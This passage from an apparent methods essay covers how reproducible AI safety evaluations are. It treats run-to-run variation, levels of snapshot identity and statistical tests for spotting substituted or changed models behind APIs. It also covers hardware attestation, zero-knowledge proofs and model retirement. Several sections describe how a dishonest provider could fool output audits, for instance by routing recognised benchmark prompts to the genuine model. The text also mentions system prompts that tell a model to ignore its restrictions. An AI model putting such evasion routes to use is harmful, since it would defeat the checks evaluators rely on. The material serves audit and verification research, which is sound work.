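If other users' traffic causes much of the variation, a team should get more consistent answers from its own server. Zhu and Zhang ran the 100 requests on an open-weight model, using a version of the serving software designed to give the same result for any batch size. On a quiet server, 98.7% of the rankings matched between runs. With eight other streams of requests running at the same time, 89.3% matched, about the same as on the most consistent commercial service.

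These figures leave out badly formatted replies. Counting those as disagreements, as the preregistered rule required, gives 92.8% on the quiet server and 83.0% on the busy one.

The result supports He's point that a busy server gives less consistent answers, but it fits less well with the 1,000 identical answers He got after changing the kernels. If the software had worked as intended, the extra traffic shouldn't have affected the answers. The software may not have covered every step of the calculation on this setup, or something else may have varied. Zhu and Zhang tested only one model on one kind of server, and they conclude only that heavy traffic can cause this much disagreement, though it may not be the cause on commercial services.

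### Why rankings exaggerate small differences

A 22% failure rate sounds serious for anyone who relies on a hosted model. But Zhu and Zhang's test was unusually strict, because a ranking of ten solutions counted as different if even two of them swapped places. Of the 22 rankings that changed, 11 differed by only one swap between neighbors. The same 100 pairs of rankings look much more consistent by other measures:

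| What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 78% |
| The solution in first place | 95% |
| The order of any two solutions | 98.6% |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs. If each pair independently kept its order with probability *q*, the whole ranking would stay the same with probability *q*⁴⁵, which is about 53% for *q* = 0.986. The actual figure was higher because the pairs aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a small error rate for pairs becomes a large one for whole rankings.

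Many of the solutions were also almost impossible to rank. In an earlier part of the study, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a question, the estimate typically moved by less than 0.01. But the smallest gap between two of the four solutions was typically about 0.0000000003, so even a tiny movement could reverse their order. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, which left little basis for ranking them. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their design created this difficulty.

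Repeating a request makes rankings more consistent only if there is a real order to find. In one simulation, Zhu and Zhang assumed that ten solutions had a true order and that each request returned it with slight errors. They then combined the rankings from several requests into one. Two combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three requests each, and 99.9% of the time with nine. Another simulation, using the nearly tied solutions from the earlier part of the study, failed the original pass mark in all 500 trials, even with 748,000 requests per trial.

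A safety test can have a milder form of the same problem. If a grader must label each answer harmful or harmless, a small change in wording can flip the label on a borderline answer. But each flip changes only one answer in the total, whereas a single swap spoils an entire ranking.

### What a fixed ID can support

Suppose that in the invented example, 12 of the first team's 500 requests always get a harmful answer, 472 never do, and 16 do half the time. A typical run then has 12 + 8 = 20 harmful answers, or 4%.

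More generally, let *p*ⱼ be the probability that request *j* gets a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is the sum of all the *p*ⱼ. If the answers are independent, the variance is the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ). Here the variance is 16 × 0.25 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2, and most runs have between 16 and 24 harmful answers. Two runs of the unchanged system give the same verdict on about 492 of the 500 requests, but the chance that they agree on all 500 is only 1 in 65,536.

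Citing a fixed model ID can therefore support a claim that a later test should give a similar rate, but not that it should give the same answers. At best, the ID leads later users to a configuration *s* with the same probability *P*(*y* | *x*; *s*) of giving answer *y* to request *x* as the one tested, and even these probabilities may shift slightly with the server's load. If a report depends on one particular answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, the team has to keep that answer, because the model may never produce it again.

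Knowing how much the results normally vary can also make a real change easier to recognize. In this example, random variation can't explain the second team's 35 harmful answers, because it could produce at most 12 + 16 = 28. The earlier estimate, that chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, didn't account for which requests were borderline. If both teams sent the same requests and graded them the same way, the system must have changed. The first team could have made this conclusion possible by running its test several times and publishing the results for each request.

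To decide whether a replication has succeeded, a team should choose in advance how large a difference in rates would matter. Zhu and Zhang recommend a similar approach instead of requiring exact matches. Suppose the second team wants to show that the rate is within one percentage point of the original. With the probabilities above, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, so one run each would often be inconclusive. Averaging five runs on each side reduces the standard deviation to about 0.25 points, which would usually be enough.

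### Three levels of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation state how precisely it identifies the model, alongside settings such as temperature and seed. They define three levels of precision, and the table shows how they apply to the first team's result.

| Level | What the team can identify | What it could claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model name | The service gave harmful answers to 4% of these requests during the test |
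| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | The same, and later users of the ID should reach the same weights, though not get identical answers |
| L2 | The hash of weights on its own server, the type of hardware, the software version and kernels designed to ignore batch size | Anyone with the same weights and setup should get very similar answers on a quiet server |

A claim at L0 covers only the period of the test, so it can't predict what the service will do next month.

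L1 depends on trusting the provider. Zhu and Zhang base it on Anthropic's promise about the weights behind a model ID, so L1 doesn't cover the classifiers and other systems around those weights.

The boundary between L0 and L1 isn't entirely clear. Zhu and Zhang place their own main tests at L0, even though the judge had a dated ID, but they call DeepSeek's constant fingerprint "L1-like." A sensible rule would be to claim L1 only if the provider explicitly promises not to change the weights, since neither a dated ID nor a fingerprint is such a promise.

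L2 gives the strongest evidence, but the private-server test shows that a team still has to check how repeatable the model's answers are, especially under heavy traffic. L2 also requires a copy of the weights, so an outside team can't reach it with a closed model.

At L0 or L1, a team can still measure how much its results vary. Zhu and Zhang's original next-day repeat of 100 requests cost about 0.30 yuan, or a few US cents. Large safety tests on expensive models would cost far more to repeat in full, but a team could repeat a sample of the requests and publish the variation alongside the model ID.

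## Ways to verify which model an endpoint serves

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, but there are two other ways to check which model an endpoint serves. Users can test statistically whether its answers resemble those of a known model, or the provider can supply attestation, which is signed evidence from its hardware of what it ran.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The statistical tests start from the null hypothesis that the endpoint's answers and a reference model's answers come from the same distribution. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the endpoint. Under the null hypothesis, *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt in the test. A good test rarely flags an endpoint that matches the reference (a low false-alarm rate) and usually flags one that doesn't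 (high power).

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for checking whether a company's endpoint for an open-weight model serves the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to a copy of the published weights. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same character. It averages these counts over three groups: pairs from the copy (*a*), pairs from the endpoint (*b*), and pairs with one answer from each (*c*). The test statistic is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

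If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic should be near zero. Suppose answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 1%, and the tester would normally reject the null hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

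In simulations with about 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. The answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine hosting companies had disclosed any optimization that would alter the answers. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company.

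These results are too old to apply to the same hosts today, but they show that hosted copies can differ from the original. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A dishonest host might notice the repeated prompts and answer those with the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The tester also runs the prompt 100 times on their own copy of the reference model. They score each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, then find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its position is 0.30. Under the null hypothesis every position is equally likely, so the positions for 100 different prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test of evenness then gives the p-value.

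The rank test reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its restrictions, but it mostly missed models whose weights had been rounded to 8 bits. When Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on live services, the character-matching test flagged one host's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The host was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

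### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts can run the same weights with different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, and they often don't document these choices. A test that compares an endpoint with one reference setup may therefore flag an honest host. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use a broader null hypothesis, that the answers come from the claimed weights under one of a set of legitimate configurations. Their test has four steps:

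1. Run each of the endpoint's answers through a local copy of the claimed model. Measure how much more surprising its tokens are than the model would expect, in standard deviations. Call this score *z*.
2. Find the temperature at which the *z* scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This allows for settings that make every answer a little more or less surprising.
3. Count the answers that still have a *z* above 3.
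4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold, which the tester sets beforehand by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Step 2 assumes that a host's settings shift the whole batch of answers, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that are improbable under the claimed model at any temperature. In one of the four test setups, the test flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of its 200 answers were this improbable.

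Mei and colleagues evaluated the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, they built batches in which a substitute model answered about 10% of 200 requests. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show how much depends on the substitute:

| Substitute model | Power, short answers | Power, longer answers |
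|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last row, the substitute is the previous release of the claimed model. With longer answers, the test's power to detect it stayed at or below 7%, even with 400 requests or a substitution rate of 25%. This limitation matters to safety evaluators because successive releases can differ greatly in safety, as the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots did.

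An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Mei and colleagues recalibrated the older tests to allow for the same legitimate configurations, and on short answers the recalibrated tests had no power to detect 10% substitution. Because Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, the comparison may understate how well the tests can perform.

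A pass also doesn't rule out a change in refusal rate, because the configurations treated as legitimate include compressed weights and a default system prompt, either of which could affect refusals. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test did flag it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. That is a correct detection if the tester cares about the served system, but a false alarm if the tester cares only about the weights.

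A cooperative host can make a much more direct check possible. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of whole distributions with checks that use a shared sampling seed. A tester who has the weights and knows the seed can compare the host's tokens with the ones a local copy would choose with the same seed.

### Where output-only tests fail

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how a provider could get past text-only tests. They found weaknesses in every method they tried.

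Asking a model to identify itself did little to verify which model was being served. Models usually named their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make a Google model identify itself as Meta's Llama. Text classifiers trained to recognize models by their writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its 8-bit copy. Benchmark scores also differed little between the two. On a large multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

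Gao and colleagues' test performed better, but it failed when the endpoint mixed in answers from a compressed copy of the model. When an 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the endpoint about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. API-TAIL's later results don't overturn this finding, because API-TAIL used different models as substitutes and treats compressed weights as legitimate.

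A provider can also recognize prompts from a public benchmark, send those to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. Safety evaluators often use public sets of harmful prompts, so a provider could recognize their tests too.

Cai and colleagues found token probabilities more informative than text because even small changes to a model's weights shift them. But the probabilities also vary a little with hardware and software, the tester needs a reference copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably detects model substitution by a determined provider.

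Metadata such as token counts can also mislead about whether two models share a lineage, meaning that they descend from the same earlier model. Many services report how many tokens each prompt contained, and two models with the same tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) should report matching counts, apart from a constant difference for hidden text such as a system prompt. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, used 24 pairs of endpoints to test whether matching counts show shared lineage, with the models' public family names as a stand-in for lineage.

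On the 12 pairs used to set the threshold, the method separated same-family and different-family pairs perfectly. Chen then fixed the threshold and tested the method on 12 new pairs. Six produced too little data, mainly because of rate limits or missing counts. Among the other six, the method correctly rejected both different-family pairs but missed two of the four same-family pairs, one of Qwen 3.8 models and one of DeepSeek V4 versions.

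The sample is small, but two clear failures are enough to show that models in one family can have different token counts. Chen concludes that a match is good evidence only of a shared tokenizer and request format. A dishonest service could also rewrite the counts.

### Detecting change in a closed model

Most of these methods test whether an endpoint serves model A or some other model. An evaluator of Claude or GPT usually wants to know instead whether the system behind one name has changed since the test. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a method for telling models apart may miss such a change because it averages out the variation within a single model. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), some identification methods deliberately ignore small changes or can only pick the closest match from a list of known models.

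Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can't use API-TAIL or the rank test on it. The only available reference is the endpoint's own earlier output. Gao and colleagues' test can use that output, with *P* as the endpoint's distribution in January, say, and *Q* as its distribution in July. This works only if someone saved the January answers. If the provider was already serving the wrong model in January, a match in July won't reveal it.

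*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this kind of monitoring with very few tokens. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model answers most prompts with the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then returns only one of them. The monitor records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then sends each one three more times whenever it checks for a change.

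Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Testers can't use the most sensitive methods on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the model doesn't return token probabilities, so testers can't track them. It also doesn't accept a custom temperature, so they can't set it to zero to look for border inputs. Testers can't turn off its reasoning either, and Chauvin and colleagues' method failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning because the first token was hidden. Testers can still compare complete answers at OpenAI's settings, but they will probably need many more requests to find a small change.

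*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's complete answers over time. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers to vectors, and compares them with a saved baseline, prompt by prompt. In trials on the team's own server, it immediately detected a new model version, a change of inference software, and a switch to 8-bit weights. It took 18 rounds to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

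Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily for 30 days, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm if the daily results are independent. Leshin and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over time and declare a change only when the total passes a threshold.

### Testing 20 harmful answers against 35

These tests can show that an endpoint's answers have changed in some way, but a safety team mainly needs to know whether its own result has changed. In the invented example, the first team got 20 harmful answers to 500 requests and the second got 35. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the usual test would compare the difference between the two rates with its standard error. The combined rate is 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%, so

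*z* = (0.07 − 0.04) / √(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.1.

A *z* of 2.1 corresponds to the 4% chance given earlier, so the difference is significant by the common 5% standard, though only just.

But if both teams sent the same 500 prompts, the two sets of answers aren't independent. Some prompts are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and the formula treats that variation as noise even though both teams faced exactly the same prompts. A paired test removes it by comparing the two answers to each prompt. Suppose the results were as follows:

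| | Harmful in the second test | Harmless in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful in the first test** | 18 | 2 |
| **Harmless in the first test** | 17 | 463 |

The paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the 19 prompts whose verdicts changed, because the 481 with the same verdict both times give no information about the direction of a change. If the system hasn't changed, a prompt with probability *p* of a harmful answer has the same probability, *p*(1 − *p*), of going from harmful to harmless as from harmless to harmful. The 19 prompts should therefore split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 2, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 0.07% of the time.

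The same totals can also give a weaker result. If no prompt got a harmful answer in both tests, 35 prompts would have changed in one direction and 20 in the other, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The second team can't tell which case applies unless the first team published its verdict on every prompt.

Sending each prompt several times gives a better estimate of its *p*, but the answers still need to be grouped by prompt. Leshin and colleagues account for this by shuffling answers only within each prompt, so they never compare an easy prompt with a hard one. Repetition also adds no new prompts, so five rounds of the test would give 2,500 answers but little more information than the first 500 about harmful requests outside the set.

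Even a p-value of 0.07% doesn't identify the cause of a difference in results. The provider might have changed the weights, a safety classifier, the system prompt or the fallback model, or the second team might have graded more strictly. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Nothing in the outputs had distinguished the hardware change from a new model.

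The team can rule out some causes itself by having one grader score both sets of saved answers and by checking the response metadata for fallbacks. But it needs internal evidence from the provider to tell whether the weights changed or something in the system around them did.

### Attestation by the provider

An ordinary signed statement from the provider wouldn't help much, because a provider that lied about its model could also sign a false statement. Attestation relies partly on hardware instead of the provider's word. Some recent processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models.

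Cai and colleagues built a small service of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the first software to load. That software then checks the disk, which holds the operating system and the inference program.
2. The inference program hashes the weights and checks that a given model name always has the same hash.
3. The program creates a cryptographic key inside the protected area. Users need this key to be sure that they are connected to that program and not to something the provider has put in between.
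4. The processor signs a report of what it measured, using a key that traces back to the chip maker.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the reported hash of the software with one calculated from its public source code.

The inference program has to be open source, or users can't tell what the hashed software does. The weights can stay secret because their hash doesn't reveal them. If two evaluators receive the same weight hash six months apart, they know the same weights were loaded both times.

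A report made at startup doesn't by itself show that those weights produced a particular answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that also certifies which model, inputs and system prompt produced each output. The signature covers a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can present an old signature as new. Hardware signatures are slow, so the design hashes the weights once, at startup, and lets one attestation cover a batch.

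The same method could attach a safety score to a closed model. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an auditing program runs a benchmark on secret weights inside a protected machine and issues a certificate linking the score to a hash of the weights. If a service later reports the same hash, users know that the score applies to its weights. If the first team's 4% had come with such a certificate, the second team could have checked whether it was testing the same weights. But the certificate covers only the weights, and a service might put different classifiers in front of them.

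Users still have to trust the chip maker's keys and the chip's resistance to physical and software attacks. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, they must also trust the provider to set the system up correctly. The hash doesn't cover anything outside the protected area, which could include the routing software and safety classifiers that affect many safety results. If the hash does cover all the software, it changes with every routine update, even those that don't affect the model's behavior. Separate hashes for the weights, classifiers and serving software would be more useful to an evaluator than a single one.

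The slowdown looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced total output by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. This was a small model on one chip, and a model spread across many chips might be affected differently.

Adoption is harder. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) wrote that attestation at commercial scale would need a key-management system that didn't yet exist for AI. Cai and colleagues demonstrated a working service, but with an open-weight model. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on Nvidia's chips, so it could attest only some of Claude's answers this way.

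### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip maker. It lets a provider prove a mathematical statement about a computation, such as that certain weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. The difficulty has always been the computing time these proofs take. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

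Song reduces the work of verification by checking only a random sample of the computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights, hidden system prompt and sampling rule without disclosing them. It then answers requests as usual and creates the proofs in the background. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU, and checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary CPU.

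Because the system relies on sampling, a provider using the default settings could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The first version also leaves out safety classifiers that run as separate models, which would need their own commitments. The system is promising research, but evaluators can't yet ask providers of leading models to use it.

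### What each method proves

| Method | What a pass shows | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Output test against a reference copy | The answers look like those of known weights | Nobody, if the weights are public |
| Output test against earlier answers | The test found no change on the chosen prompts | Whoever saved the earlier answers |
| Attestation | Protected hardware loaded weights and software with these hashes | The provider, using suitable chips |
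| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider has a computation that matches its commitment, within a set tolerance | The provider |

Output tests are the only option when a provider won't cooperate, but they are the easiest to defeat. If a provider tuned a changed model to pass these tests, attestation would still expose the change if it affected anything the hardware measures.

The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If the second team received the same attested hash of the weights as the first, but a paired test still showed more harmful answers, it could rule out the weights and check the classifiers, system prompt, settings and grading. If the hash had changed but the rate of harmful answers on these prompts was similar, the team would know that it had tested a new model and that the first team's other results might not apply to it.

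## Registration, retirement and credit for closed models

Output tests and attestation work only on a model that still answers requests, so once a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer check its old safety results.

Software citation requires only that the identifier and its description outlive the software, so a retired hosted model could be cited even though it can no longer be tested. In the earlier notation, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that ID *i* reaches in context *c*. Let *d*(*i*) be a public description of what *i* stands for. After retirement, *r*(*i*; *c*) no longer exists, but *d*(*i*) can last as long as someone maintains it.

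Ristea and Mavroudis would call a claim about a retired model unbound, since the identifier no longer leads to the system. The claim would still be unbound if the model had a DOI, but the DOI would lead to *d*(*i*), so readers could at least learn what the team had tested.

### How quickly models disappear

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests for a retired model fail with a "not found" error. Anthropic also gives the earliest date it expects to retire each new model, usually about a year after release, but calls these dates tentative. Its earlier policy, *Model Deprecations*, guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year from launch and promised at least six months' notice.

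OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants such as gpt-5.3-codex. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

The table shows some recent shutdowns, with each snapshot's age counted from the date in its ID.

| Snapshot | Announcement | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
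|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | September 26, 2025 | March 26, 2026 | 36 months |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | April 22, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 9 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | June 5, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 months |

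Anthropic retired eight Claude models in 2026. If a team had published a safety result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day Anthropic announced the model's retirement, other researchers would have had two months to read the paper, find funding and repeat the test.

The gpt-realtime-mini snapshot in the table is the one the first team in the earlier example would have reached on January 5, 2026. The second team could have investigated the disagreement by testing both snapshots, but only until July 23. The argument over GPT-4 and prime numbers has a similar problem, because nobody can now use OpenAI's public service to check whether the March 2023 version called almost every number prime.

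A model can also outlast the settings a team used to test it. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic released a version of its API that rejects temperature, top_p and top_k for every model, so a team that wants to repeat an old test of Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero has to use an earlier API version. OpenAI planned to close its Evals platform, where customers built and ran their own tests, on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their tests only there had to move them.

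Models on outside hosts can disappear even faster. Sarkar finished a round of measurements on June 11, 2026, and on August 17 checked whether the host still offered the 15 open models named in the study. The host had withdrawn ten of them, three on June 16 and seven on July 15, and it answered requests for them with an error that gave the retirement date. Four of the ten were among the eight models in the main results, and Sarkar had tried most of the other six only briefly.

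One company's service disappeared, but anyone with a copy of an open model's weights could still run the model. However, Sarkar had measured how consistently the models answered on that service, and a private copy might behave differently. The study could still support new analysis because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. Sarkar also cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study to text-davinci-003 after OpenAI withdrew it.

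Notice periods don't cover every loss of access. In June 2026, less than a week after Fable 5's launch, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026). The government lifted its restrictions after a weeks-long dispute, as CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports. Both models are active again, so a model ID that stops working may work again later.

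The companies' own records of model retirements are imperfect. In an entry dated June 30, 2025, Anthropic recommends replacing Claude Opus 3 with Opus 4.8, a model that didn't exist at the time, so the company must have edited the entry later. OpenAI lists gpt-4-1106-preview both as shut down in March 2026 and as due to shut down that October. Such inconsistencies could mislead someone trying to establish whether a replication was possible on a particular date.

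### Preserved weights and access to retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, whereas storing weights is cheap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as going further than other AI labs had, but also wanted practical ways to preserve access.

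The promise means that Anthropic could bring a model back, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so. It also doesn't mention the classifiers, system prompts and serving software that Anthropic would need to restore the product as it was. If Anthropic reloaded Fable 5's weights in 2030 behind a new biology classifier, researchers could learn something about the weights by testing the model, but little about what users could get from the product in July 2026, when the classifier was stricter. Outsiders also can't confirm that the stored weights are the ones Anthropic served.

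Anthropic also writes a report on each model it retires. It interviews the model about its development and use, records any preferences the model expresses about future models, and adds the company's analysis of the deployment. Anthropic says it will preserve these reports but doesn't promise to publish them. A dated list of every safeguard used with the model would be more useful to an evaluator.

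Claude Opus 3 is an example of continued access after retirement. Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and offered it through the API to people who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API access liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because researchers find it interesting and many users are fond of it, and the update doesn't commit the company to doing the same for other models. API access is more useful to a safety team than the website because the team can supply its own system prompt and save the complete responses.

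OpenAI's closest equivalent is commercial. The company says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for them) through its sales team. A large company with a product to maintain might find this worthwhile, but a university group that wants to repeat one test probably couldn't afford it.

Neither company therefore offers researchers general access to its retired models. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) called on developers and policymakers to create such access. It accepts that companies may reasonably restrict outdated models, and proposes balancing this interest against research that compares versions. *AI model history is being lost*, an online essay, adds that when hosted models disappear, the public loses historical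 evidence and a means of holding companies accountable. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models hinders research and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

### The argument for open weights

If hosted models keep disappearing, perhaps researchers should avoid them. Michaelov and colleagues make the most systematic case for this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers usually want a result to tell them something about a model's future behavior. This requires the name to keep referring to the same model.
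2. Closed models don't meet this requirement, because providers change them, retire them and rarely disclose how they run them. This is the versioning problem.
3. A closed product combines a language model with filters, hidden prompts and other parts. Outsiders can't tell which part produced a result, which is the credit assignment problem.
4. A closed product returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities behind the text or the model's internal states. This is the information restriction problem.
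5. Open weights remove these obstacles for most purposes. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, run it without the surrounding product and read the probability of every possible next token.

They conclude that researchers should use an open-weight model whenever possible. Researchers who use a closed model should justify the choice and describe how they dealt with the problems, and reviewers may treat failure to do so as grounds for rejection. How many of the problems apply depends on the study's aim. The safety examples in this table are invented.

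| Aim | What a closed model would have to overcome | Example in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | None of the three | One harmful answer from a public service |
| Evaluate a model | Versioning | A harmful-answer rate that should hold next month |
| Compare models | Versioning and credit assignment | Whether one lab's safety training beats another's |
| Explain behavior from outputs | All three | Whether training on more code makes models less honest |
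| Study internal mechanisms | A closed model is unsuitable | Which internal activity comes before a refusal |

Michaelov and colleagues say that solving the versioning problem would require a provider to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give assurances that people can trust. They knew of no provider that did all three. Anthropic now promises that the weights behind each model ID won't change, and it usually keeps a model available for a year or more, which partly meets the first two conditions. But it retires the model afterward, and customers can't verify the promise about the weights.

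Credit assignment is a serious problem when explaining a result from a product with classifiers like Fable 5's, but a study of the product as a whole doesn't need to separate its parts. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if the versioning problem were solved, people could evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products, though they still couldn't learn why one does better than another.

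The information problem depends on what is being measured. One of their examples tests whether a model understands the physical world, using a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if its first choice would be "clothes", and text alone can't show this. In medicine, a doctor might need to know how confident a model is in its diagnosis, but its stated confidence may not match the probabilities it computed. A harmful-answer rate, though, can be measured from text, so the first team in the invented example could count 20 harmful answers without seeing any probabilities.

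Open weights solve less in practice than the last premise suggests, because a researcher gets their full benefit only by running a saved copy. Several companies' endpoints for open-weight models failed Gao and colleagues' test, and Sarkar's host withdrew ten models in a month. Michaelov and colleagues recommend low-cost hosts of this kind to researchers who can't run a large model themselves, but are too generous in writing that these services resolve the versioning problem.

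The strongest reply is that many safety questions are about closed products that people already use. Parents who want to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers can't find out from a study of a different, downloadable model, however careful. Studying open models also won't reveal a dangerous capability that only a company's newest closed model has. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree. They recommend testing deployed systems in research on how AI affects people and on possible harms, and ask authors to justify the choice explicitly.

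However, they value such studies mainly as existence proofs with limited generality, and safety decisions often need more than that. A regulator who learns that a product gave one harmful answer still has to know whether this happens once in ten requests or once in a million. That rate must also hold for some time, so the versioning problem applies here too. The argument therefore gives evaluators a good reason to prefer open models when studying training or internal mechanisms, and to demand better records from the provider when studying a closed product.

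### Who could register a closed model

A provider could register its own models under DataCite's rules, and it knows when it releases or retires them. But DOIs for snapshots of closed commercial models seem to be very rare or nonexistent.

One option is a restricted deposit, in which an archive publishes a description of the weights but does not give the public access to the files. This would meet nearly all the requirements of software citation for a closed model. But a leading model's weights are very valuable, and thieves could misuse a dangerous model, so few companies would hand over their weights and few archives would want to guard them.

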